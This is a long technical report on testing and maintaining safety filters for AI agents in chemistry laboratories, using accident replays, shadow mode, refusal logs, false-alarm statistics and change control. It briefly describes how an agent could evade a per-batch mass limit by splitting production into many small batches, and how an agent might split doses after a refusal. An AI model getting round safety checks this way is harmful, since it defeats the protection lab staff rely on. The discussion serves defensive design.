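At Texas Tech University, the danger came from the quantity of a compound, which is much easier to write into a rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes a chemistry project on detecting explosives. The two professors in charge had limited students to making 100 milligrams of any compound. They had told some students and assumed that the senior ones would tell the rest. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit, and they thought "very small amounts" meant 200 to 300 milligrams.

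Two students needed enough of one compound for a series of tests and worried that separate batches might differ. Without consulting the professors, they decided to make about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the spoken limit. They had found that small wet samples did not explode on impact and assumed that a larger amount would not either. On 7 January 2010, the compound detonated while the senior student was stirring it by hand. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

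A filter can easily represent a limit on mass. In the real laboratory, though, the students worked by hand and sent no commands, so the filter would have had nothing to check. To test the rule, the tester has to imagine that a machine measured out the ingredients and that the filter calculated the expected amount of product from them. The filter would then have had to apply the quantity rule by the start of the synthesis, and a refusal would have come in time.

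Whether the rule fires depends on its mass limit. After the accident, a safety board for the whole research programme recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, following Navy guidelines under which this amount can injure people but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratory. The students had made batches of 50 to 300 milligrams in the month before the accident, and these can serve as a second test of the rule.

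| Limit | Where it came from | 10 g batch | 300 mg batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | The professors, after the accident | Refuse | Refuse |
| 100 mg | The professors, by word of mouth | Refuse | Refuse |
| 300 mg | Upper end of what the students believed | Refuse | Pass |
| 500 mg | The programme's safety board, after the accident | Refuse | Pass |

All four limits would stop the 10-gram batch, so the fact that a laboratory's limit prevents this accident is almost no evidence that it is the right one. The mass is uncertain because nobody weighed the product, but all four would also stop a batch of 5 or 20 grams. A replay tests a limit closely only when the amount involved in the accident was near that limit.

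The table also leaves out an easy way around the rule. A student or an AI agent could make a hundred batches of 100 milligrams and store them in one jar. Each batch would be within the professors' limit, but the jar would hold 10 grams. The rule should therefore also limit the total amount stored in one place, which requires the filter to keep an inventory.

The missing knowledge was of a different kind from that at T2. Nobody had established whether wetting the compound made larger amounts safe. The professors did know that quantity mattered and had picked a limit, but they had only stated it in conversation. Writing it into a filter would have forced them to settle it, and the students would have learned of it the first time the filter refused a request.

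About three years earlier, the group had also had a warning when a student used the wrong units and made 30 grams of an explosive compound. A professor noticed at a meeting and immediately split it into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported the incident outside the research groups. A tester can also replay this incident, and the result depends on whether the filter converts units before comparing numbers.

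No filter on the instruments could have made the student put his goggles back on or stopped him from stirring. It also could not have fixed the organisational problems the Board found. The laboratory had no written procedures for this work, and the university's safety inspectors had no power to close a laboratory and did not report directly to anyone who could enforce their findings. After a refusal, the students would still have had a reason to want 10 grams, and without a professor to ask, they might have made the batch by hand.

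### A list tested on 167 accidents

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) compares two sets of regulatory rules with the serious uncontrolled reactions that occurred in the United States from January 1980 to June 2001. It found 167 such reactions, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a standard that requires companies to manage the hazards of processes involving large quantities of flammable chemicals or any of 137 listed highly hazardous chemicals. OSHA listed 38 of these for their reactivity, choosing only chemicals rated 3 or 4 on the National Fire Protection Association's (NFPA) 0-to-4 instability scale. The Environmental Protection Agency has a separate list based on toxicity and flammability, not reactivity.

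More than half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that neither agency's process-safety rules covered. For the OSHA standard alone, the Board found that 30% of the accidents involved covered chemicals and 50% did not. It could not classify the other 20%. The standard's true coverage is therefore between 30% and 50%, and a filter built on the same list would have had no rule for the chemicals in at least half of the accidents.

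An obvious remedy is to make the list longer, and the study contains the figures to test it.

| NFPA instability rating | Share of the 167 accidents |
|---|---|
| 4 (most unstable) | 3% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0 (normally stable) | 21% |
| No published rating | 36% |

Adding every chemical rated 1 or 2 would raise the share from 11% to 42%. The ratings describe how a substance behaves on its own or with water, but many accidents happen because of what people mix it with or how hot it gets. The Board attributes 36% of the accidents to incompatible chemicals, 35% to runaway reactions and 10% to materials sensitive to heat or impact, with the rest unknown. It concludes that lists of individual chemicals are an inadequate basis for regulating reactive hazards. A longer list would also be of limited help to a laboratory filter unless the filter's rules covered combinations, temperatures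 and quantities too.

One of the accidents shows that a filter with a perfect table of combinations can still fail if a chemical is misidentified. At the Whitehall Leather Company in 1999, a night supervisor had only ever received one chemical, called "pickle acid" on site. When a driver arrived with a different one, the supervisor took it for the usual delivery and sent him to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals produced a poisonous gas that killed the driver. A filter that relied on the supervisor's label would have checked pickle acid against itself and allowed the transfer.

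The records gave causes for only 37 of the 167 accidents, so the causes are less certain than the coverage. An accident could have several causes: 17 involved inadequate procedures for storing or handling chemicals, 16 inadequate evaluation of a hazard, 10 inadequate training and 9 a failure to identify the hazard. Only one of the 37 involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. Across all 167, more than 90% involved hazards already documented in the literature. A team writing rules could therefore have found most of these hazards by reading, but it would have had to know which of thousands of entries applied to its own equipment.

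The study has limited use as a score for list-based filters. The Board warns that its collection is only a sample and can't show rates or trends. The Board also excluded laboratories and looked only at accidents with serious consequences. "Covered" means only that a chemical was on the list or counted as flammable. The study counted accidents from before OSHA issued the standard in 1992, and listing the chemicals involved would not necessarily have prevented them. Of the four questions, the study addresses whether a rule existed, but not whether it would have worked in time.

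The T2 accident happened five years after the study described this gap, and the rules still did not cover it. T2 had no chemicals on OSHA's list, and OSHA's tests showed that the mixture in the first step did not count as a flammable liquid. The Environmental Protection Agency's list did not cover T2's chemicals either.

### Where to find more cases

The Board's full investigations make the best replays because they include times, temperatures and a discussion of what the investigators could not determine, but there are few of them. The records of the 167 accidents are more numerous but much less detailed. According to EHS Today, the Board released them as text and as a spreadsheet, listing the place, date and impact of each accident, plus the chemicals and causes where available. That is enough to check whether a compatibility table lists a pair of chemicals, but usually not enough to reconstruct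 a sequence of commands.

Larger databases had similar problems when the Board reviewed them. OSHA's inspection records contained 70% of the accidents but labeled none as reactive, so a search for that label would have missed them all. Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers had a database of 12,000 accidents, a quarter of which included lessons learned.

The Chemical Safety Library is a free collection of hazardous laboratory reactions that the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit group of life-science organisations, launched in 2017. Scientific Computing World's *The Pistoia Alliance announces number of reactions in its Chemical Safety Library* reports that it held 138 reactions a year later. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, now hosts the library and lets people submit incidents confidentially. The entries focus on reactions between two or more reagents, according to DCHAS's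 *Pistoia Alliance Chemical Safety Library (CSL)* (2023), a presentation on laboratory safety resources. They are therefore well suited to testing a compatibility table, but less suited to testing a rule about a stopped stirrer or a failed cooling pump, where the reagents are the intended ones and the problem is timing.

*Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* is the standard reference for reactions that have gone wrong. It is organised by chemical, which helps with writing rules but gives a tester little of the sequence of events needed for a replay. The collections also overlap. Chemistry World reports that the Chemical Safety Library incorporates information from Bretherick and from the American Chemical Society's safety letters, so a tester who uses all three may count one accident three times. The library's data also goes into PubChem, one of the sources of *LabGuard*'s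 rules, so a filter with rules from PubChem may already include rules based on the library cases used to test it.

Near-misses would be especially valuable because they show which hazards people caught by luck or alertness, but they are also the hardest to find. Gasparotto and colleagues cite statistics in which more than a quarter of academic laboratory staff had experienced accidents or injuries that went unreported. In its 2011 Texas Tech study, the Board noted that the United States had no national system for tracking laboratory incidents and near-misses. It had gathered preliminary information on 120 university incidents since 2001. Gasparotto and colleagues attribute the same total to the Board for 2001 to 2018, so the figure is almost certainly incomplete for that longer period and is not a sound basis for calculating an accident rate.

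All these collections are weighted towards accidents that hurt somebody or destroyed something, so a filter that does well on them may still miss small, frequent mistakes. The collections also contain few or no cases in which an AI agent chose the commands.

### Writing the rule after reading the report

Anyone who has read about the T2 accident can write a rule that would have prevented it. "Do not heat this mixture unless two independent water supplies are working" would pass the replay, but so would "Do not make this additive in Jacksonville". The replay shows that the rule language can express a suitable rule, which is useful to know, but not that anyone would have written that rule in 2007.

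Hindsight also distorts the test in less obvious ways. A tester who knows the outcome will include the cooling problem in the state description and leave out the many other things the operator was watching. A programmer who knows the filter will tend to choose accidents that it can represent. And if developers repair a filter after studying an accident, replaying that accident makes the filter look better than it is, as repeated tests on the same bugs did for RABIT.

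The remedy is to freeze the rules before anyone looks at the test cases, by storing a dated copy of the rule set and its configuration files. Somebody who has not seen the rules then chooses the accidents by a fixed criterion, such as all batch reactor accidents the Board investigated in a given period, and converts them into commands and readings. The laboratory runs all of them and publishes all the results, including those where the filter could not represent the hazard. If the laboratory repairs a rule because of an accident, it can still use that accident to check later edits, but no longer as evidence of how the filter handles unseen accidents.

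Splitting the cases by date is stricter. A team can write its rules using only what was in print by the end of 2006 and then replay T2. It could use the 1960 patent and the Board's 2002 study, but not the Board's measurements of the second reaction. Setting aside later knowledge is difficult for people who already know the case, and perhaps impossible for a language model that drafts the rules, because the T2 report has been public since 2009 and was probably in the model's training data. Accidents that happen after the rules are frozen are more reliable test cases, though the laboratory may have to wait years for enough of them. Even then the sample will be small. If a filter would have prevented 8 of 10 unseen accidents, and those 10 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true prevention rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

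The self-driving car company Waymo has published a similar replay of car crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In 39, it replaced the other vehicle, and it avoided 32 crashes, made 4 less severe and changed nothing in 3, where another vehicle hit it from behind.

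Choosing crashes by place and period made it harder to pick only flattering ones. It was also sensible to separate the two roles, because they test different things. A car that obeys the speed limit will avoid many crashes that a speeding driver caused, just as a filter with a mass limit avoids the Texas Tech explosion. Responding to somebody else's mistake is harder, and is more like handling a cooling failure in the middle of a run. However, Waymo was testing its own product, and past human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only an automated driver would make. Similarly, past chemical accidents can't show what happens when an AI agent tries settings no chemist would have thought of.

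Chemical accidents are harder to replay than traffic accidents because simulating what happens after a refusal requires knowing how fast the reaction runs and how much heat it gives off. At T2, finding this out took a dozen laboratory tests after the explosion. No one appears to have published a replay of historical accidents for a chemistry filter. The tests of RABIT, *LabGuard*, *AEGIS* and *APEXA* all used planted errors or invented scenarios. A modest first attempt could apply a frozen rule set to ten of the Board's investigations and answer the four questions for each. For many of them, the answer to the second question would probably be "no", because somebody opened a valve or loaded a drum by hand and the filter would never have received a command.

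## Records from working laboratories

Unlike accident archives and planted faults, the records of a working laboratory contain real commands from real agents, so they can show how often a filter intervenes, whether those interventions were correct, and how much work they delay. The records are much less useful for finding missed hazards, because a dangerous command that passes the filter and by luck causes no harm looks the same in the log as a safe one.

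### Running a new filter in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a filter checks every command and records whether it would have refused it, but doesn't block anything. Suppose the team tests the 35 °C rule for the small reactor this way for two weeks and logs 40 doses that the rule would have refused. If the chemist finds that 38 of them took place at 34 °C with the reaction running normally, the team can reconsider the limit before the rule ruins an experiment.

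*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, recommends introducing a filter in four stages. At first the software only logs actions. Next it computes verdicts in shadow mode, and reviewers compare them with existing practice. It then enforces a few rules for well-understood actions. Finally, it extends enforcement once the team knows how much review work the rules create.

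*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for a company's AI requests. Its operators also try new controls on real traffic before enforcing them, partly because a usage limit switched on partway through a period counts earlier use and can block the next request at once. In a chemistry laboratory, a new daily limit on reagent B switched on at noon would likewise count the morning's doses and might stop a reaction halfway.

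The team should decide in advance what result would justify switching the filter on. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, did this for a program that looks for plausible but false statements in the output of an AI agent system. Wu set the conditions for activation before reading the shadow data, because people who build a detector want it to pass. The first shadow run exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. During 12 observed days of active use, the program raised no alarms, so Wu reports its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, as undefined. This is a small study of one system by the person who runs it, but a laboratory could copy the procedure.

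A filter in shadow mode doesn't enforce its verdicts, so the old protection has to stay on. Its later verdicts in a run can also be misleading. If the filter would have refused the first dose of B, the pump still delivers it, and every later verdict is based on flask contents that an active filter would have prevented. Shadow mode also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, for example by retrying or by splitting the dose into smaller ones.

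### A laboratory agent with a refusal log

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, dated November 2026, appears to contain the most detailed refusal log so far from an AI agent in a chemistry laboratory. The agent ran a liquid chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Chemists prepared 28 wells by hand to find out which oxidant best turns p-toluidine into an azo dye. The wells covered six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls.

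The agent ordered and submitted the measurements and interpreted the results. A researcher approved the wells, method, injection volume and maximum number of injections once, after which the agent needed no approval for individual measurements. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests.

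| Check | Requests refused or deferred | Where the check ran | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent execution disabled | 1 | Agent software | An injection before the researcher had enabled the agent |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | Agent software | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Instrument claim conflict | 2 | Instrument computer | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
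| Repeated identical call | 3 | Agent software | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| Well already queued | 3 | Agent software | Spending two injections on one queued well |
| Instrument queue full | 1 | Instrument computer | Exceeding the queue's limit of 20 runs |
| Total | 12 | | |

These counts show that six kinds of check worked on a real instrument, and that the agent could continue after a refusal. For example, when the software blocked the agent's injection because the researcher had not yet enabled execution, the agent posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review.

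The 12 refused requests amount to 2.6% of the tool calls, but this percentage is not very informative because tool calls also include reading files and searching the literature. Ten of the 12 came from attempts to submit a well, and the campaign's timeline shows 31 submissions that went through. By that count, the checks stopped roughly a quarter of the attempts. All 12 refusals fell within the first 52 minutes, so the table contains none from the long unattended stretch. The instrument computer refused one more request after the researchers had exported the log.

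The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so the log contains no evidence of whether those checks would have stopped it. Nobody used the emergency stop either.

The log also can't be used to work out how many hazards got through, because nobody had labelled the agent's requests as safe or unsafe. The paper describes its checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that they control access to the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is dangerous. The checks did pass injections from two wells that gave no usable data, probably because the sample transfer had failed. The software had confirmed only that both samples existed in the database, not that they were in the wells. This wasted only some instrument time, but a dosing filter that relies on a record of what is in a flask can fail in the same way with worse results.

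A refusal log can also fail to show a change to the limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, but if it had used 25, the log would have shown no refusal.

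### Reviewing refusals and sampling permitted commands

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, points out that block rates are not error rates, because calculating errors requires examples with known or independently judged answers. For example, if the reactor's filter refuses half as many doses this month as last, the agent may have improved, or the torque sensor may have stuck at a normal reading.

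A chemist can sort the filter's refusals into justified refusals, false alarms, and refusals of dangerous commands for the wrong reason. The last group matters because the filter may allow the same command next time. Repeats should count once, because an agent that sends the same forbidden dose 50 times has tested only one rule in one situation.

Any hazards the filter missed are among the commands it permitted, and there are usually far too many of those to review. Checking a random sample can leave the number of missed hazards very uncertain. Suppose the filter correctly refused 20 dangerous commands in a year and permitted 10,000 others, and the chemist checks 300 of those at random and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the permitted commands, or about 100, could still be dangerous. The filter might have missed 100 of 120 dangerous commands, or 83%.

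The chemist can check commands more efficiently by concentrating on those that are more likely to be dangerous, such as doses close to a limit, steps that release heat, and combinations of settings that nobody has used before. The chemist should still check some of the rest at random, because this selection will miss hazards that nobody foresaw.

The reviewer should check what happened in the flask as well as the command. *AEGIS* warns that a pipetting robot can fail physically without its log flagging the failure, and that the resulting bad data then feeds into the next experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalysis campaign in which a language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

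### Accidents and near-misses

Refusal logs from other self-driving laboratories are hard to find, although some now run for days. Müller and colleagues connected an agent to a flow-chemistry robot, which pumps reagents through narrow tubes where they react. Over five days and 23 experiments, the agent raised the yield from 30% to 59%. The robot's control service allows only one campaign at a time and rejects conditions outside the equipment's current capabilities. Before any chemistry begins, a technician also has to certify on site that the right vials are in the right places, which the software cannot detect.

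Detailed public accounts of accidents in such laboratories are also rare. One of the few describes a broken glass door at the Hein Lab, an accident that damaged equipment but injured no one. *Safe-SDL* says that incidents in self-driving laboratories typically reveal an incomplete scope, missing sensors or too little checking of AI-generated procedures. *LabRobFail* (2026), a set of tests for recognising robot failures in chemistry laboratories, uses simulated failures because real failure data are scarce. The scarcity of reports is poor evidence of safety, because there are few self-driving laboratories and they have little reason to publish their mistakes.

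Near-misses could fill part of the gap. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines a near-miss as any incident that could have become an accident, and its examples include equipment failures and unexpected reactions. A near-miss is especially useful when a person stopped a command that the filter had passed, because it confirms that the filter missed a hazard. The record should include the command, the laboratory state at that moment, the actual condition of the equipment and the version of the rules, so that the team can run the incident through the filter again, as it would an old accident.

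People often don't write these records down. According to R&D World, the research group at Texas Tech had two near-misses before the 2010 explosion, and the university formally documented neither.

*Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories track measures including incidents per operating hour, the share of safe operations that the filter flags, and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it. The list omits the rate of missed hazards. Incidents per hour is only a partial substitute, because most dangerous commands that get through may not hurt anyone.

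### False alarms as a safety problem

False alarms waste time. People also learn from them that the filter is often wrong and may stop using it, as the Berlinguette Lab's staff did with their safety sensors. *VeriWeave Govern* warns that if a filter sends too many harmless cases to people for review, teams may bypass it or approve requests mechanically.

In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. The problem was the number of alarms, many of which were genuine, but sorting through false alarms also takes up an operator's time.

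Recent tests of AI agents show how high the false-alarm rate can be. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or sending money. They applied the rules to recordings of office agents, some of which had received malicious instructions. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In banking, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

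The cause was mostly missing data. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule against paying without approval blocked every payment. A reactor would have the same problem if its torque sensor never sent readings to the filter, because the mixing rule would then block every dose. The remedy would be to connect the sensor rather than loosen the rule.

False alarms are an even bigger burden when real hazards are rare. Suppose a laboratory's filter flagged dangerous and harmless runs at the same overall rates as these rules, and one run in 100 was dangerous. In 1,000 runs, the filter would flag 7 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 290 of the 990 harmless ones. Staff would see about 41 false alarms for every real one, and might dismiss the real ones along with the rest. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about 0.7% of harmless runs.

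A safety check can raise fewer false alarms without missing more hazards. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested ways to handle changes between an agent's decision and its action. They used scripted operations on a database, such as restarting jobs and deleting files, and included 1,600 harmless changes for each method.

| When the software blocks the action | Harmless changes blocked | Laboratory counterpart |
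|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | Refuse the dose because somebody moved an unrelated flask |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | Refuse the dose because somebody added a note to the flask's record |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | Refuse the dose because the flask has cooled below 35 °C |

All three methods stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered, so the extra false alarms did not improve safety in these tests. But the method based on stated conditions let through all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't mention. Precise rules make a filter easier to use, but they also make its safety depend more on the review that listed the conditions.

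A laboratory should count false alarms separately for each rule. RABIT raised none in its tests, but a filter in daily use checks many more kinds of safe command. If one rule causes most of the false alarms, the team can repair it before somebody disables the whole filter. Any bypass should expire automatically, perhaps at the end of the shift, because people forget to switch protection back on.

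### What failure-free operation can prove

Suppose a filter has faced n unsafe commands and stopped every one. If its true miss rate is p and the commands are independent, the probability of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a filter catches all 30 unsafe commands in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% takes 299 unsafe commands with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

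Process plants already have a scale for such claims in IEC 61511, a standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. It sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SIL) by their average probability of failing when needed. The last column below shows how many unsafe commands a filter would have to stop without a miss to support the upper end of each level's probability range at 95% confidence.

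| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Unsafe commands stopped without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

A filter does not qualify for SIL 2 just by stopping 299 unsafe commands. Engineers usually calculate the probability of failure from hardware failure rates, and the standard deals with design mistakes, such as a wrong limit, mainly through requirements on how people specify, build and check the system. It also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from an ordinary control system that doesn't meet those requirements, and a software filter on a laboratory computer would normally be such a system. The comparison is still useful for scale. Gasparotto and colleagues wanted SIL 3 for two safeguards on their laboratory apparatus, and a filter would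 have to stop about 3,000 unsafe commands without a miss to show a comparable miss rate.

Only unsafe commands count towards n. Passing a million harmless commands shows that a filter lets people work, but it is no evidence that the filter stops hazards. If an agent sends 50 instrument commands a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, the laboratory will need about 16 years to collect 299 unsafe commands. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* includes no requests known to be chemically dangerous, so the upper bound on the miss rate for such requests is 100%.

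Testers can reach 299 much sooner by writing dangerous commands themselves, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of command they wrote. A thousand doses at 8 mL/min, for example, provide almost no evidence about how the filter handles a cold flask. For the bound to apply to future operation, the tested commands have to resemble those the agent will send, in kind and in proportion.

The mix of commands from an AI agent can shift without warning. A new model, or the same model with different instructions, may try different settings. In simulated campaigns on the dye data, the agent behind the refusal log usually chose promising wells first when it had few injections. In the one campaign with enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order. A single number in the approval form was apparently enough to change its behaviour. Evidence about the filter also becomes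 weaker when somebody edits the rules.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the general case that tests cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates. They were thinking of requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for aircraft. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, they calculate the probability that it survives another t hours as

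t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 500 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 500 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 5,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion failure-free hours first. Strong earlier evidence can improve the odds, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that evidence, which somebody has to justify.

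Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing continues. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total running time under test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse the repair could make the system.

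A laboratory filter has an easier reliability target than an aircraft. A miss rate of 1% may be acceptable if a relay, a relief valve and a fume hood back up the filter, and careful testing can support that figure for a narrow scope. If the filter is the only protection against an explosion, the acceptable rate is much lower, and no realistic number of months without an incident will demonstrate that the filter meets it.

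### Checking that each rule still fires

A rule may stop working within a few months because a cable has come loose or somebody has renamed a command, and nobody will notice until the rule is needed. Process plants check for this with proof tests, in which staff periodically trigger each safety function to see whether it responds.

How often to test depends on how often the protection breaks without anyone noticing. If such faults occur at an average rate λ and staff test every T years, a fault exists for about half the interval before a test reveals it. The protection is therefore out of action for a fraction

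λT / 2

of the time. Suppose the torque sensor sticks at a normal reading once in ten years on average. With a yearly test, the mixing rule is blind about 5% of the time, and with a monthly test about 0.4%. On the IEC 61511 scale, that is the difference between the SIL 1 band and the SIL 2 band for this one component. If the limit in the rule is wrong, more frequent testing will not help.

For the mixing rule, a technician can put the pump's tubing in a bottle of water, stop the stirrer and request a dose of 1 mL. The filter should refuse the request and give the stopped stirrer as the reason. Once the stirrer is running again, the filter should pass the same request. The test should use the same route as a real command, because a check inside the filter program would miss a pump that the filter no longer controls. Wu found a similar fault during development, when the program was in active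 mode but its verdicts had no effect.

Wu also disabled the rules one at a time, as in mutation testing, and confirmed that without each rule, the past incident it was meant to catch got through. All six known incident patterns in the test set triggered the program, but none of four new ones did. Proof tests have the same limit, because staff can test only the rules they already have.

The protections that were never triggered during normal work need these tests most. In the dye campaign, those would be the approved-method list, the injection limit and the emergency stop. A technician could request an unapproved method, request one injection more than the limit, and press the stop while harmless solvent runs are waiting in the queue. Afterwards, somebody has to put the tubing back, restore the settings and release the stop, and a second person should check that all of this was done.

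## Controlling changes to the rules

A proof test shows whether a rule still works when nobody has deliberately changed anything. But research laboratories constantly change things on purpose, and a worksheet, a solver's proof or a year of logs applies only to the version people examined. In HSE's *Out of control*, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of about a fifth of the incidents. The usual defence is management of change, in which people describe, assess, approve, test and record each proposed change before it takes effect.

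### How a small change undoes a correct rule

Some of the most awkward changes are to the experiment rather than the rules. The reactor's filter refuses reagent B once the contents reach 68 °C. A 5 mL portion that reacts late adds only about 6 °C, so this limit keeps the flask below 75 °C, where the mixture decomposes. Suppose the chemist switches to a solvent that stores less heat, so that warming the contents by 1 °C takes 300 J instead of 480 J. The same portion now adds about 10 °C, and the flask can reach 78 °C, although the rule is unchanged and still passes all its tests.

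Renaming a device can cause a similar problem. If somebody renames the dosing pump from "pump_B" to "pump_2", a rule written for "pump_B" no longer applies to it. The pump will then run without that rule if the filter allows unlisted commands. If the filter refuses them, it will block the pump until somebody notices.

Firmware, the software inside an instrument, is harder to keep track of because the manufacturer may update it. Yang and colleagues warn that even small changes in hardware, firmware or configuration can alter what an unchanged script does. They also note that some instruments reply to a command immediately, while others can reply only when they have finished carrying it out. If an update made the dosing pump reply immediately instead of after dosing, the filter would start checking for heat from a portion that was still in the tubing. It might then treat remaining heat from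 the previous portion as proof that the new one had reacted.

An easy precaution is to write the assumptions next to each limit. The entry for the 68 °C limit might read "assumes 480 J/°C, portions of at most 5 mL, and a jacket at or below 60 °C". Anyone who changes the solvent can then search the rule file for the limits that depend on it.

### Flixborough and CrowdStrike

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. The Court of Inquiry, in *The Flixborough Disaster* (1975), blamed a temporary pipe. The plant processed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors. Two months before the explosion, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed that reactor, and connected the fourth to the sixth with a 20-inch pipe. The pipe had a double bend, because the reactors stood at different heights, and flexible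 bellows at each end.

Staff checked that the pipe was wide enough and that a straight pipe would withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the forces that the pressure would exert on a bent pipe held between bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and the pressure test did not reach the pressure at which the safety valve would open. The post of works engineer was vacant at the time. Engineers have since disputed the exact sequence of failures, but there is no doubt that the design work was missing.

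The pipe carried production for most of those two months, so it must have looked sound. The Court recommended designing and testing modifications to the same standard as the original plant. Similarly, an edited limit in a filter needs the same kind of scrutiny as the original limit, even if the edit takes ten seconds.

In the second case, a new file of detection rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike, which sells security software that watches what programs do on a computer and stops suspicious behaviour, sent the file to customers on 19 July 2024. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 2024) explains that the rule format had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the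 missing value. A new rule required a specific entry there, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the format, and rules of the same type had run without trouble since March. But those tests and rules all had the permissive entry in the last field, so none of them covered the case that failed. An automatic validator approved the file because it too assumed 21 values, and a test oracle can't detect an error in an assumption it shares with the thing it is testing.

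The company released new versions of its program in stages but sent rule files to everyone at once. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many that had crashed could not run long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. A laboratory should therefore load a new rule file into the actual filter program before release, and check that it can restore the old file when the filter won't start.

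### What the regulations require

At large American chemical plants, paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*, a state version of the rule, lists five points that the procedures must address before any change. The table applies these points, with little adjustment, to a chemist's request to raise the reactor's jacket set-point limit from 60 to 75 °C.

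| Point to settle | Entry for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The product crystallises below 65 °C and blocks the drain, and a 75 °C jacket would keep it dissolved |
| Impact on safety and health | Hotter contents, more vapour, less margin before decomposition |
| Changes to operating procedures | A new warming step after the last dose of B |
| Time period | Permanent, after a trial of ten batches |
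| Authorisation | A second chemist and the person responsible for the filter |

The employer also has to update the safety information and operating procedures, and to inform and train the people whose work the change affects before they start the changed process. For the reactor, a technician who has learned that 70 °C is always a sign of a problem needs to know about the new warming step.

The procedures need not cover a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. If the specification lists only a pump's flow rate and materials, a new pump of the same model with newer firmware may satisfy it even if the pump replies to commands differently. The specification for an instrument that receives commands through a filter should therefore include the firmware version, the units and the way the instrument acknowledges a command.

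IEC 61511 requires an analysis of how a proposed modification would affect safety. If the modification could affect safety, the engineers return to the earliest stage of the system's life cycle that it touches and redo the work from that stage onward. The reactor team would return to the hazard review for a new temperature limit, but only to the programming stage to correct a spelling mistake in an alarm message.

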